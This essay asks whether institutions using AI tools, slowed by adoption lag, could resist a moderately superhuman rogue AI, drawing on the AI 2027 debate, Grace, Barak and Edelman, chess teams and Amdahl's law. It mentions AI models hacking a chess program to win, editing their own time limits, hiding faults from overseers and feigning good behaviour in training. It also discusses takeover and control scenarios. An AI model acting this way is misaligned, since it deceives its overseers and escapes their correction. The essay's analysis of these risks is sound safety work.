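# Adoption Lag: Can Human Institutions with AI Tools Keep Pace with Autonomous AI?

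## Who would a rogue AI be competing against?

AI safety researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system will one day escape human control and try to seize power. Whether it could succeed depends both on the system and on its opponents, which would be governments, companies and security teams with AI of their own. How good their AI is when they need it depends on adoption lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its routine use in a given institution. An institution with a long lag would face the hostile system with AI a year or two older than the best available, or with none.

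### The comparison with chimpanzees

The familiar argument that humanity would lose compares species. Humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, not the other way round. A machine smarter than humans would therefore decide what happens to humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose writer finds the analogy compelling and then questions it, cites a 2017 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used it against the AI researcher François Chollet. Envisioning's glossary entry *Gorilla Problem* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularising a version about gorillas.

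The comparison gets the source of human power partly wrong. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people have now, yet had neither. Human power grew over thousands of years because people built on the inventions of their ancestors. Other animals use sticks and stones, and some shape simple tools, but none improves on what earlier generations made. Vinding calls the step from no accumulated technology to some a "zero-to-one difference". It can happen only once, so an AI cannot gain the same advantage over humans by repeating it.

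That is a good objection to reasoning from brain size. It is less reassuring about the outcome of a conflict, since an army with spears also has accumulated technology but is still outmatched by an army with machine guns.

The more important difference is that people can use the same kind of AI that they might have to oppose. They can give it instructions in ordinary language, and AI companies sell access to it. A troop of chimpanzees cannot turn a poacher's rifle, radio and map against the poacher, because using them takes language and training that chimpanzees cannot acquire. A fair comparison would give the chimpanzees human advisers of their own, perhaps a little less clever than the poacher. This is why Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares advanced AI with humans who have state-of-the-art AI, not with unaided humans.

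Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applied the same idea in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI in this scenario gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

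Perhaps it can, but somebody has to own the second-strongest AI, trust it and put it to work on buildings. Vitalik himself notes that large parts of government still run on pen and paper, though security doesn't require it.

### Agents, tools and rogue systems

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps toward a goal, using software and networks, without a person approving each step. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of "deep research" products, which plan how to research a question on the internet and then carry out the plan. In response to the worry that machines don't really have goals, the article says it makes sense to describe a self-driving car as having the goal of reaching its destination, as long as this helps people predict what the car will do. Words like "aim" and "want" need mean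 no more than this when applied to AI.

A *rogue AI* is an AI agent that pursues aims nobody authorised and resists or evades correction. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers would be rogue if staff ordered it to shut down and it copied itself to a machine outside the company and carried on. A single unauthorised action is not enough. 80,000 Hours describes an AI system for scientific research that tried, without authorisation, to edit the code enforcing its own time limit, but one attempt does not show that a system persists in its own aims against correction. The same caution applies to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without permission.

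Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* instead defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. A badly designed autonomous weapon might meet this definition even if it never resisted its operators. An agent that stole a little computing time and hid the theft probably would not, though it would be rogue in the sense above.

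An *AI tool* is AI that people direct and supervise. Vitalik mentions a small example, Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans locally for threats such as suspicious web addresses. Here the term also covers agents that work under human orders. If a security team tells an agent to search the company's software for flaws overnight and report in the morning, the agent is still a tool, even though it may work alone for hours. Grace uses the word more narrowly, for systems that leave it to a person to look at the objective and decide what to ask for. The wider meaning suits a comparison between institutions and rogue systems because institutions already use agents. It also means that the same model can be a tool in one place and rogue in another. An *AI-equipped institution* is a government body, company or other organisation whose staff and procedures regularly use such tools.

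An AI tool might be safe to use because it is *aligned*, meaning it has the same goals as its users, or because it is *controlled*, meaning outside limits and checks keep it safe whatever its goals. In a case from the 80,000 Hours article, researchers asked some AI models only to "win" at chess, and the models hacked the chess program so that it declared an instant checkmate. An aligned model would have played the game, because the researchers wanted an honest win. A controlled model might have been just as inclined to cheat, but the researchers would have run the chess program on a machine the model could not alter. An institution can use either kind, though control requires someone to build and maintain the limits.

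An institution's *adoption lag* for a capability is the time between when a *frontier model* first has that capability and when the institution routinely uses it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. Suppose a frontier model first becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and in October a hospital's computer staff start using AI to search for such flaws every week. The hospital's lag for that capability is nine months. The lag may start well before anyone outside the company can buy the capability, and may continue well after the hospital has signed a contract. A second hospital in the same city might take three years. Society as a whole has no single lag, and an average across institutions would hide the slow ones, which an attacker can look for.

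### The claim and its four conditions

The claim examined here is that a rogue AI moderately more capable than the best humans could not overpower a civilisation whose institutions use AI tools nearly as capable as the rogue AI.

"Overpower" is a strong word. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, which argues the opposite case, defines "defeat" as an AI killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from *incapacitation*, in which people lose the means to feed and house themselves and to build decent lives, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A rogue AI could do terrible damage without achieving any of these. Shutting a country's hospitals for a week, for example,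 would be a disaster but would not disprove the claim.

For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Institutions can get the tools.
2. They put the tools to use in time.
3. People do not slow the tools down too much.
4. The tools stay on the institutions' side.

An institution can get a tool only if somebody has built it and will let the institution have it. A capable model does not become a defensive product on its own. In the online discussion that followed Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. One missing product proves little about defence in general, but it does show that a need and a suitable technology can both exist without anyone using the technology to meet the need.

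Whether defenders adopt AI tools in time depends on how fast the rogue AI can act. Kokotajlo suspected that in a period of very rapid AI progress, defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that six months seemed fine because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would themselves take years.

Institutions can also be slow to use AI tools after they adopt them. An institution may have an excellent tool but require a person to approve each thing it does, or forbid it to touch the systems that most need protecting. Often there are good reasons for this. To defend the computers that run nuclear weapons, an AI might need deep access to those computers, or at least to their source code, and any sensible official would hesitate to grant it. A rogue AI doesn't face these restrictions because it doesn't need anyone's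 permission to act.

The last condition is that the defenders' AIs are loyal. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* summarises the strategy-stealing assumption, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: if researchers solve the alignment problem, aligned AIs can fight for control just as hard as rogue ones, and the outcome becomes a matter of numbers. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, objected that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would have to come from AI systems already in league with the attacker. Those systems could fail to produce it, or produce poor versions. He thought adding more AI companies might not help, since they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

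Each condition needs different evidence. Suppliers' access rules help show whether institutions can get the tools, and surveys of firms and government offices help show how soon they use them. Trials of people working with AI help show how much effort supervision takes, and tests of the models' own behaviour help show whether the tools are loyal. The conditions also affect one another. An official who distrusts a tool will adopt it later and spend more effort supervising it. An institution that skips its checks in order to adopt a tool quickly is exposed to more harm if the tool turns out to be disloyal.

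Not every institution has to meet every condition. Vitalik argues that defences against AI manipulation don't need universal adoption, and that it may be enough to equip decision-makers such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers. This is plausible for persuasion but much less so for computer networks, where an intruder can enter through whichever organisation is furthest behind.

### Why the claim stops at moderately superhuman AI

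Grace uses "superhuman" for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". The claim covers roughly these systems, but the range is vague because there is no agreed scale for ability above the human level.

Vinding notes that a beginner at chess rates about 300 and that the best human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while estimates put perfect play at around 3600. He takes this as a sign that the best humans may be closer to the ceiling than people suppose. But a player 700 points behind has a winning percentage of about 1.5, so a gap that looks modest on the rating scale can be decisive, at least against a player without help. This is one more reason the tools matter so much to the claim, because a grandmaster allowed to consult a strong chess program is no longer 700 points behind.

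The number of AI systems matters as well as how capable each one is. Grace thinks that if AI systems were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world. If they were together as capable as a million present-day civilisations, she thinks they probably could. In one route to disaster that 80,000 Hours describes, companies run perhaps hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system that has concealed its real aims. No single copy exceeds the limit on the claim, but all of them together might. However, these copies are the institutions' own tools, which people believed were under control, so their turning against the institutions belongs under the fourth condition. Another route in the article, in which many different AI systems unite against humanity, belongs there too.

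The defenders' hope depends on having something nearly as good as the attacker, and against a vastly superhuman system they might not. Even Vitalik, who is optimistic about defence, calls it unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Demski argued that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method of attack than any that people could think of, so showing that each known method might fail is weak reassurance. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong powers, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative.

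Figures on how quickly a bank buys software or a ministry approves it can help in judging rivals of roughly similar ability, but they are of very little help when the opponent outclasses every tool the bank or ministry could buy. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo instead favours making sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned.

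## Why might institutions with AI tools hold their own?

A rogue AI of moderate ability would appear in a world where people own nearly everything and many of them have good AI too. Writers who doubt it could take over rely on one or both of these facts.

### People get better when their tools do

Grace calls human-level ability a moving target. Her argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. What people can do depends on their tools, and AI is now one of those tools.
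2. If people keep getting tool versions of each new AI ability, they improve whenever AI does.
3. So an AI agent may never have an overwhelming advantage over people at the tasks that matter.

In her example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than someone with an image generator in late 2022.

Similarly, the advantage a weapon gives depends on what the other side has. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. The Inca had no steel swords or horses, and no time to get them. A far smaller force with modern weapons could probably have done the same, but no soldier today can conquer a modern city alone, because its defenders have modern weapons too.

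Grace argues that a smaller gap between people with AI tools and AI agents weakens the pressure that moves power to AI systems, so people lose control more slowly and can prevent it more easily, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy. She says explicitly that she isn't arguing that people might be better than AI systems, and she grants that an agent keeps some advantages over a person with a tool, such as smoother use of its own abilities. Even if she is entirely right, people could still eventually lose control, but they would have more time, which helps only if institutions use it.

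The best reply is that the second step holds only if institutions adopt new AI tools quickly. Image generators were easy to adopt because people could try them on a home computer without anyone's approval, and a bad picture did no harm. A tool that guards a hospital's network is much harder to adopt. If adoption took two years, the hospital would not improve as soon as AI does.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or don't apply to a slightly different version of the case for catastrophe. In one such version, the danger comes from later systems rather than the first superhuman ones. Companies will keep building more capable AI because people want to solve harder problems with it, and eventually some system will be capable enough to overpower everyone. But the capability needed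 to do so also rises as people learn to control AI and use some AI systems to monitor others, and nobody knows whether AI capability or this threshold will rise faster. This is a serious worry about the long run, but it does little to weaken the claim about moderately superhuman AI.

### One clever machine against a whole society

Vinding's point about chimpanzees was that human power accumulated over generations. Grace applies a similar idea to individual machines. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob can do this without being cleverer than Alice because he has what millions of people discovered before him, and because banks and the internet let him deal with strangers.

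She reasons from there roughly as follows:

1. People are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and coordinate, and much less because each of them is clever.
2. Any one person, however clever, adds almost nothing to the shared stock of technology.
3. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would add only a little more, so it could not outdo a whole society by itself.

A person twice as clever as anyone else can at most earn more and buy a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. By her estimate, someone who expects a single entity slightly smarter than a person to produce even better weapons is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

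The obvious reply is that an AI can work with copies of itself, as many as it has computers to run. A hundred thousand capable copies would be something like a Manhattan Project that needed no sleep or housing. They could also draw on much of what humanity knows, because it is on the internet. Grace accepts a good deal of this. She guesses that AI systems are better than people both at extracting knowledge from the shared stock and at coordinating, so they may be in a stronger position than the usual argument from individual intelligence implies.

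In a footnote, she also describes a case where an AI only slightly better than the best individual could outdo all of humanity. Suppose mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty nine, and adding more mathematicians of the same ability doesn't help with a problem of difficulty ten. An AI would need to be only a little better than the best mathematician to solve a problem that nobody else can. Finding a new kind of software flaw might be like this if it takes one insight that nobody has had.

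Some knowledge isn't written down. People learn it by copying habits and working beside others, and a factory contains know-how that even its owner couldn't explain. Grace thinks AI systems could probably acquire this knowledge too, provided people give them the same opportunities as human workers. A fugitive AI would have few such opportunities, so her argument is strong against a single clever system hiding on stolen computers but weak against a hundred thousand copies in a data centre, especially if the owner trusts them.

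### Long plans and short tasks

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also think that most people misunderstand the contest. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they compare an AI that has long-term goals with people who use AI built for short-term goals.

They say that a system has a goal if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. A goal is long-term if it takes about as much planning as conquering the world, across years and large numbers of people. Winning a chess game and designing a bridge that carries a given load at the lowest cost are both short-term goals. Short-term AI can act by itself, for example by driving a car or trading shares. It is short-term because somebody can judge each piece of work on its own merits soon after it is finished.

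Their argument has four steps:

1. People can lose control to AI only if some powerful AI has long-term goals.
2. Such an AI must also be much more powerful than people who use short-term AI, because those people will be its opponents.
3. Long-range planning is the kind of work in which extra intelligence helps least.
4. So an AI with long-term goals will probably not have a decisive advantage over people who use short-term AI.

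Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They mainly argue that extra intelligence helps little with long plans, and their main comparison is with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model does much better than a simple one a few days ahead, but months ahead neither does much better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries are similarly hard to predict because they involve many people who are themselves hard to predict. A chess program can sacrifice its queen for an advantage many moves later only because the rules and the board stay the same.

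Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They expect AI engineers to be enormously valuable, but an AI chief executive to be only slightly better than a human one, if better at all. An AI adviser can explain its advice, such as why selling a product at a loss for now will gain the firm market share. If an AI chief executive had a plan too complicated to explain, the board would have to trust it blindly for years, which Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would do.

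They also think long-term planning is hard to teach to a machine. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and at every step it has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins everything. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, but for 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000, so the system would almost never succeed and would have very little to learn from. A system learning to play a game can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but one learning to run a company can't.

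Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

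This is the weakest part of their case. In the same table, the heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, and the heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6. Scores rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if intelligence helps people run large organisations. Leaders also need charm, nerve and connections, which an army test hardly measures, and an AI might be good at some of those. Figures about people are also weak evidence about abilities beyond the human range.

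The weather comparison has a different weakness, which is that planning years ahead doesn't require forecasting years ahead. Somebody who wants power can gather money, allies and computers now and decide later how to use them, since they will be useful in almost any future. Economies have grown for centuries although nobody can forecast next year's share prices. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay commented that an AI needs only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, so they would have to show that no such plan exists.

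Short-term AI might also not stay short-term. If a company rewards an AI programmer whenever its software appears to work, the AI could learn to hide faults. If the company finds some of these faults months later and trains the AI not to produce them, it may end up favouring systems that hide their faults for even longer. A system that already had a long-term goal might also do every training task well so that its developers would leave the goal alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that short-term training could produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving good goals to an AI that is meant to have long-term ones. They could add that a few accidents wouldn't defeat their argument, because people need only some dependable short-term AI. That reply is much weaker if most AI systems are so similar that they go wrong together.

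Even if companies could limit their AI to short-term goals, they might not want to. If an AI with long-term goals were slightly more useful, a firm that refused to use it would lose business to firms that did. The tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves have also been getting longer, and in July 2025 Vitalik cited a trend of their length doubling about every seven months. A task of several hours is still much shorter than a campaign of several years, but Barak and Edelman's argument becomes less useful as the gap shrinks.

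I would not expect a sudden collapse of the distinction, though, since

 even an agent that works alone for a whole day usually has somebody to check the result at the end of it.

The essay also assumes that people will have short-term AI when they need it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak still believes that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, but he argues that institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, so people can't rely on existing systems alone to make AI safe. Airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes but took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. He also cites MD5, a method for checking whether anyone has altered data. Experts knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020.

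### Giving both sides the new technology

Vitalik's complaint about *AI 2027* was that only the attacker seems to benefit from progress. His argument goes like this:

1. In the scenario, AI has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, a year before it kills nearly everyone.
2. Technology that powerful would greatly improve defences against disease, hacking and manipulation.
3. An attack in 2030 would therefore meet defences far better than today's, and would probably not succeed in one clean stroke.

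He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever anybody does, and he doesn't say that people would win. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

For biological attacks, Vitalik proposes combining several defences. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Combined, they might cut it by a factor of 18. He thinks a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

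This depends heavily on how many people have the defences. Suppose each defence reaches only half the places or people it should, and the three work independently. The factor of 4 falls to 1.6, the factor of 3 to 1.5, and the factor of 1.5 to 1.2. Together they cut transmission by a factor of only about 2.9. So half the adoption gives much less than half the protection, and a disease that would have died out at full adoption could still spread widely. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a commenter called Viliam guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of people would have prepared.

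Vitalik says he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. A bug finder would be very dangerous at first if only attackers had it, but he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the end, once software developers have equally good tools and can find bugs before release. He supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, though this is weak evidence because the trend comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. He also points out that *AI 2027* has a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the machines that keep people alive, superintelligence would be less capable than the scenario assumes.

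That is a fair point against *AI 2027*, but it is less helpful to a water company facing a moderately superhuman AI. The company has old software and no hundred million superintelligent programmers, and better checks on new programs do nothing for old ones until someone repairs or replaces them.

To counter AI manipulation, he would give each person an AI that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the extremely persuasive AI they are listening to, so that it could point out the tricks. He would also like people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single system could mislead everyone.

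Vitalik acknowledges that all of this depends on three conditions. The attacker must not control all police and other physical security. The attacker must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And people must still want to defend themselves, which they won't if the attacker controls what they read and hear.

### What Kokotajlo concedes and what he doesn't

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees with parts of this. He accepts that longer timelines leave more room to develop and install defences. He suspects that the real outcome would be messier than his scenario, perhaps a war instead of a single strike. He also grants that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare the countermeasures quickly enough.

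But he doesn't think there would be such a company. As he imagines the scenario, the leading AI companies spend 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the new technology then comes from AI systems that share the same bad aims. In the ending where everyone dies, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can build the loyal adviser that is supposed to protect people from manipulation. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects that aligning its AI would put a company more than three months behind.

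He also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. Vitalik's conditions might stop a single attack from defeating France, but to win a war, France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China, as well as protect its power grid from hacking.

Tom Davidson, who had argued that a six-month delay might not matter, pressed Kokotajlo on whether an AI could hold back useful defences without anyone noticing. Davidson suggested that the company's staff could ask human experts for the fifty best defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's, and that it would be suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo replied that experts could also list the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and quite possibly OpenAI would be doing none of them, yet this wouldn't cause an outcry. Lukas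 Finnveden answered that pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI, and that a company's staff have at least that much influence over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees who didn't.

The two men disagree mainly about who would control the best AI, and less about air filters and computer bugs. Vitalik's argument depends on several independent groups having AI of similar quality, while Kokotajlo predicts that only one or two groups will have the best AI, and that it will have fooled them. If Kokotajlo is right, faster adoption could make matters worse, because institutions would be installing the attacker's products.

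He challenged Vitalik to write a rival scenario of a few pages, and predicted where it would go wrong. Somebody in the story would have to build and distribute the protective tools, but nobody could build them until 2028, when the hostile AI might already be working to stop them. This is a good challenge because it makes optimists say when their defences would be ready. His objection is weaker if AI improves more slowly than in *AI 2027*, or if the hostile system has escaped, rather than being the leading company's trusted product.

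### The defenders' head start

Institutions would also have advantages that don't come from AI. Grace mentions money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty, and says she knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence must eventually beat all of these. Among people it often doesn't. Those with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence, which is far too little to give them control over everyone else. But laws stop these people from simply taking what others have, and a rogue AI would be trying to get around those laws.

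Only some uses of these advantages require fast adoption. An institution can often refuse, disconnect or confiscate something without AI, but it usually needs AI to notice a skilled intruder or to find software flaws as quickly as the intruder does.

*Money* starts almost entirely in human hands. AI systems don't normally receive wages, and Grace notes that the income from their work goes to their owners. A rogue AI would have to steal money or find people willing to earn it and hold it for the AI. A government that already has the authority to spend can pay for spare equipment, emergency staff or rewards for information within days. But its money is much less useful for AI defence until it has chosen a product, bought it and taught people to use it, which may not happen until after an attack.

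*Computing power* may be the most important advantage, because AI needs it to run and improve. Barak and Edelman argue that performance may depend on data and computing resources in ways that clever programming can't get around. If so, a rogue AI could not make itself vastly more capable just by rewriting its own code. It would need more machines, and the owners could refuse to provide them. Owners can switch off a machine without new technology, but they first have to know which one, and finding a well-hidden AI among millions of ordinary programs may require AI monitoring that is already in place. Barak proposes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power should always go to safety research, monitoring and similar protections, which would let owners use their machines for defence. This would not help against an AI that the owner trusts, since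 that AI would already have the machines.

*Legal authority* works without AI tools, at least in principle. Courts and governments can freeze accounts, seize equipment and refuse to let AI systems own property. The law also lets people make credible promises. Davidson argued in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that this could help if several misaligned AI systems were considering an alliance. People could offer one of them a reward, backed by legal institutions, for informing on the rest. The other systems' promises would be harder to trust because those systems were planning to lie and break the law. Finnveden liked the idea, but thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would offer AI systems a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Legal authority can also be slow. An official who already has the power to disconnect a data centre may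 need only minutes to do it, but a legislature may need years to create that power. Faster adoption of AI would do little to shorten that delay, so the remedy is to give someone the power beforehand.

*Numbers* are harder to assess. There are about eight billion people, and they can guard buildings, repair power lines and notice when something is wrong. Grace adds that AI systems may at first do only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, mostly on jobs people gave them, leaving little for seizing power. She presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. As AI does more of the thinking, the number of people matters less, and the number of AI systems working for each side matters more. Institutions could have far more of these than a fugitive AI, but only the systems already running when the attack comes would count, not those with unactivated licences or still awaiting the security department's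 approval.

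## Can people using AI tools match an AI that acts alone?

Suppose an institution already has its AI running when a rogue AI attacks, and the two sides' models are equally good. People direct the institution's AI and decide what it may do, while nobody directs the rogue AI. These people slow the work down and sometimes overrule their AI when it is right, but they also have knowledge and powers it lacks.

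### Three advantages of acting alone

Grace lists three advantages that an AI agent may have over a person with an equally capable tool:

1. There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if nobody can train such a capable system without producing an agent.
2. An agent knows the final goal and can fit every step to it. A tool that handles one part of a larger problem doesn't know what the part is for.
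3. An agent uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic does sums more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

She is unsure whether the first two matter much. They matter less if the tool is itself an agent working under human orders, because the institution can tell it the final goal. But stating that goal is harder than it sounds. A hospital wants both a secure network and doctors who can reach patient records within seconds, and probably nobody has written down how much of one it would give up for the other. A rogue AI whose only goal is to stay on the network has no such conflict.

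Grace argues that the third advantage matters more for quick, unimportant tasks. Being good at mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but someone making one large financial decision can use a calculator, and fetching it adds little to the time the decision takes. So she thinks the gap between agents and people with tools could be small for large, important tasks such as advanced science.

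That argument is convincing for a task with one big decision, but many large tasks consist of thousands of small decisions, each depending on the one before. Suppose that driving an intruder out of a company's network takes 2,000 decisions and an AI needs two seconds for each. Working alone, the AI would finish in a little over an hour. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each decision, the work would take nearly 18 hours, even if that person never took a break.

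Grace allows that even in the world she describes, where people with tools do most advanced science, agents have a substantial advantage in "rapidly evolving strategic situations". A fight with a rogue AI would be one of those, so her argument is less reassuring about who would win it than about who will do the world's research.

### How much do human steps slow the work?

Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI. People must still do a share h of the original work, and AI does the rest s times faster. The human part still takes h. The rest used to take 1 − h and now takes (1 − h)/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

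1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and they normally use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel.

If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of its original time, so the institution finishes it about 8.5 times faster. A rogue AI using the same model for the whole job would finish it 50 times faster, which is nearly six times the institution's speed. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

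| Share of work people must do | AI 50 times faster | AI 500 times faster | Limit at any AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| None | 50 | 500 | No limit |

In the first row, a model ten times as fast barely helps. The tenth of the job that people do still takes just as long, so no AI can make the whole job more than 10 times as fast. Halving the human share would speed up the institution's work more than the faster model does.

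In one respect, the formula overestimates how fast institutions can work with AI. Checking an AI's work is a new task, so the human share can grow when the AI arrives. Requests also wait in queues, and a decision that takes one minute can wait a whole weekend if it reaches the manager's inbox on Friday evening. On the other hand, an institution can divide the human steps among its staff. Ten people can approve ten requests in the time one person takes to approve one, although they can't make a single decision ten times as fast.

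A rogue AI may also have to wait for things, such as a delivery, a chemical reaction or a reply from somebody it is trying to deceive. Suppose such waiting makes up 30 per cent of the original job for both sides, and the institution still needs people for another 10 per cent. If AI does everything else 50 times faster, the rogue AI speeds up 3.2 times and the institution 2.4 times, so the rogue AI is only about 1.3 times as fast as the institution. Human approval would thus be a serious disadvantage in a fight inside computer networks, where there is little such waiting, but a fairly small one in a race to build factories.

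### What happened to chess teams

Chess players have tested for decades what a person adds to a computer. In *freestyle* chess, players may use computers without restriction during the game. In the best-known case, described in the blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer playing alone.

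In freestyle chess, where people can use computers to help them play, the people seem to have added something, but how much depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. It uses a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle players and 849 by computers playing alone. If people had added nothing, the freestyle players should have taken roughly half of the top 100 places. They took 85 when ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

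In centaur chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players mostly chose which program to follow when their programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). They didn't usually add their own judgement about chess. The programs later became so strong that choosing between them no longer made sense. When new programs with different strengths made the choice useful again, another program did the choosing.

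Human help stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have far more time for each move and may use computers. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a published guide recommended castling, and the programs of the time also rated that move highly, but it led to a dead draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move that won, for reasons too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. After much stronger programs based on neural networks arrived, he won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

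These draws suggest that hardly anybody can add enough to beat another person with the same machine. They don't prove that people make the machines worse. The draws are fairly good news for defenders, who would be happy with one. But a rogue AI would not wait for defenders to make each move, as a correspondence player's opponent has to.

In a post shared in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern predicted that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that chess has a limited set of moves and hides nothing from the players, so we can learn little from it about other human work. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and others should not have drawn general lessons from successful human-machine chess teams. That is fair, and it makes chess weak evidence for either side.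 Still, people were useful in chess only while the programs had weaknesses that a person could find, and an institution should not assume that its staff will always be able to find such weaknesses in AI.

### When a person has the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

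On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

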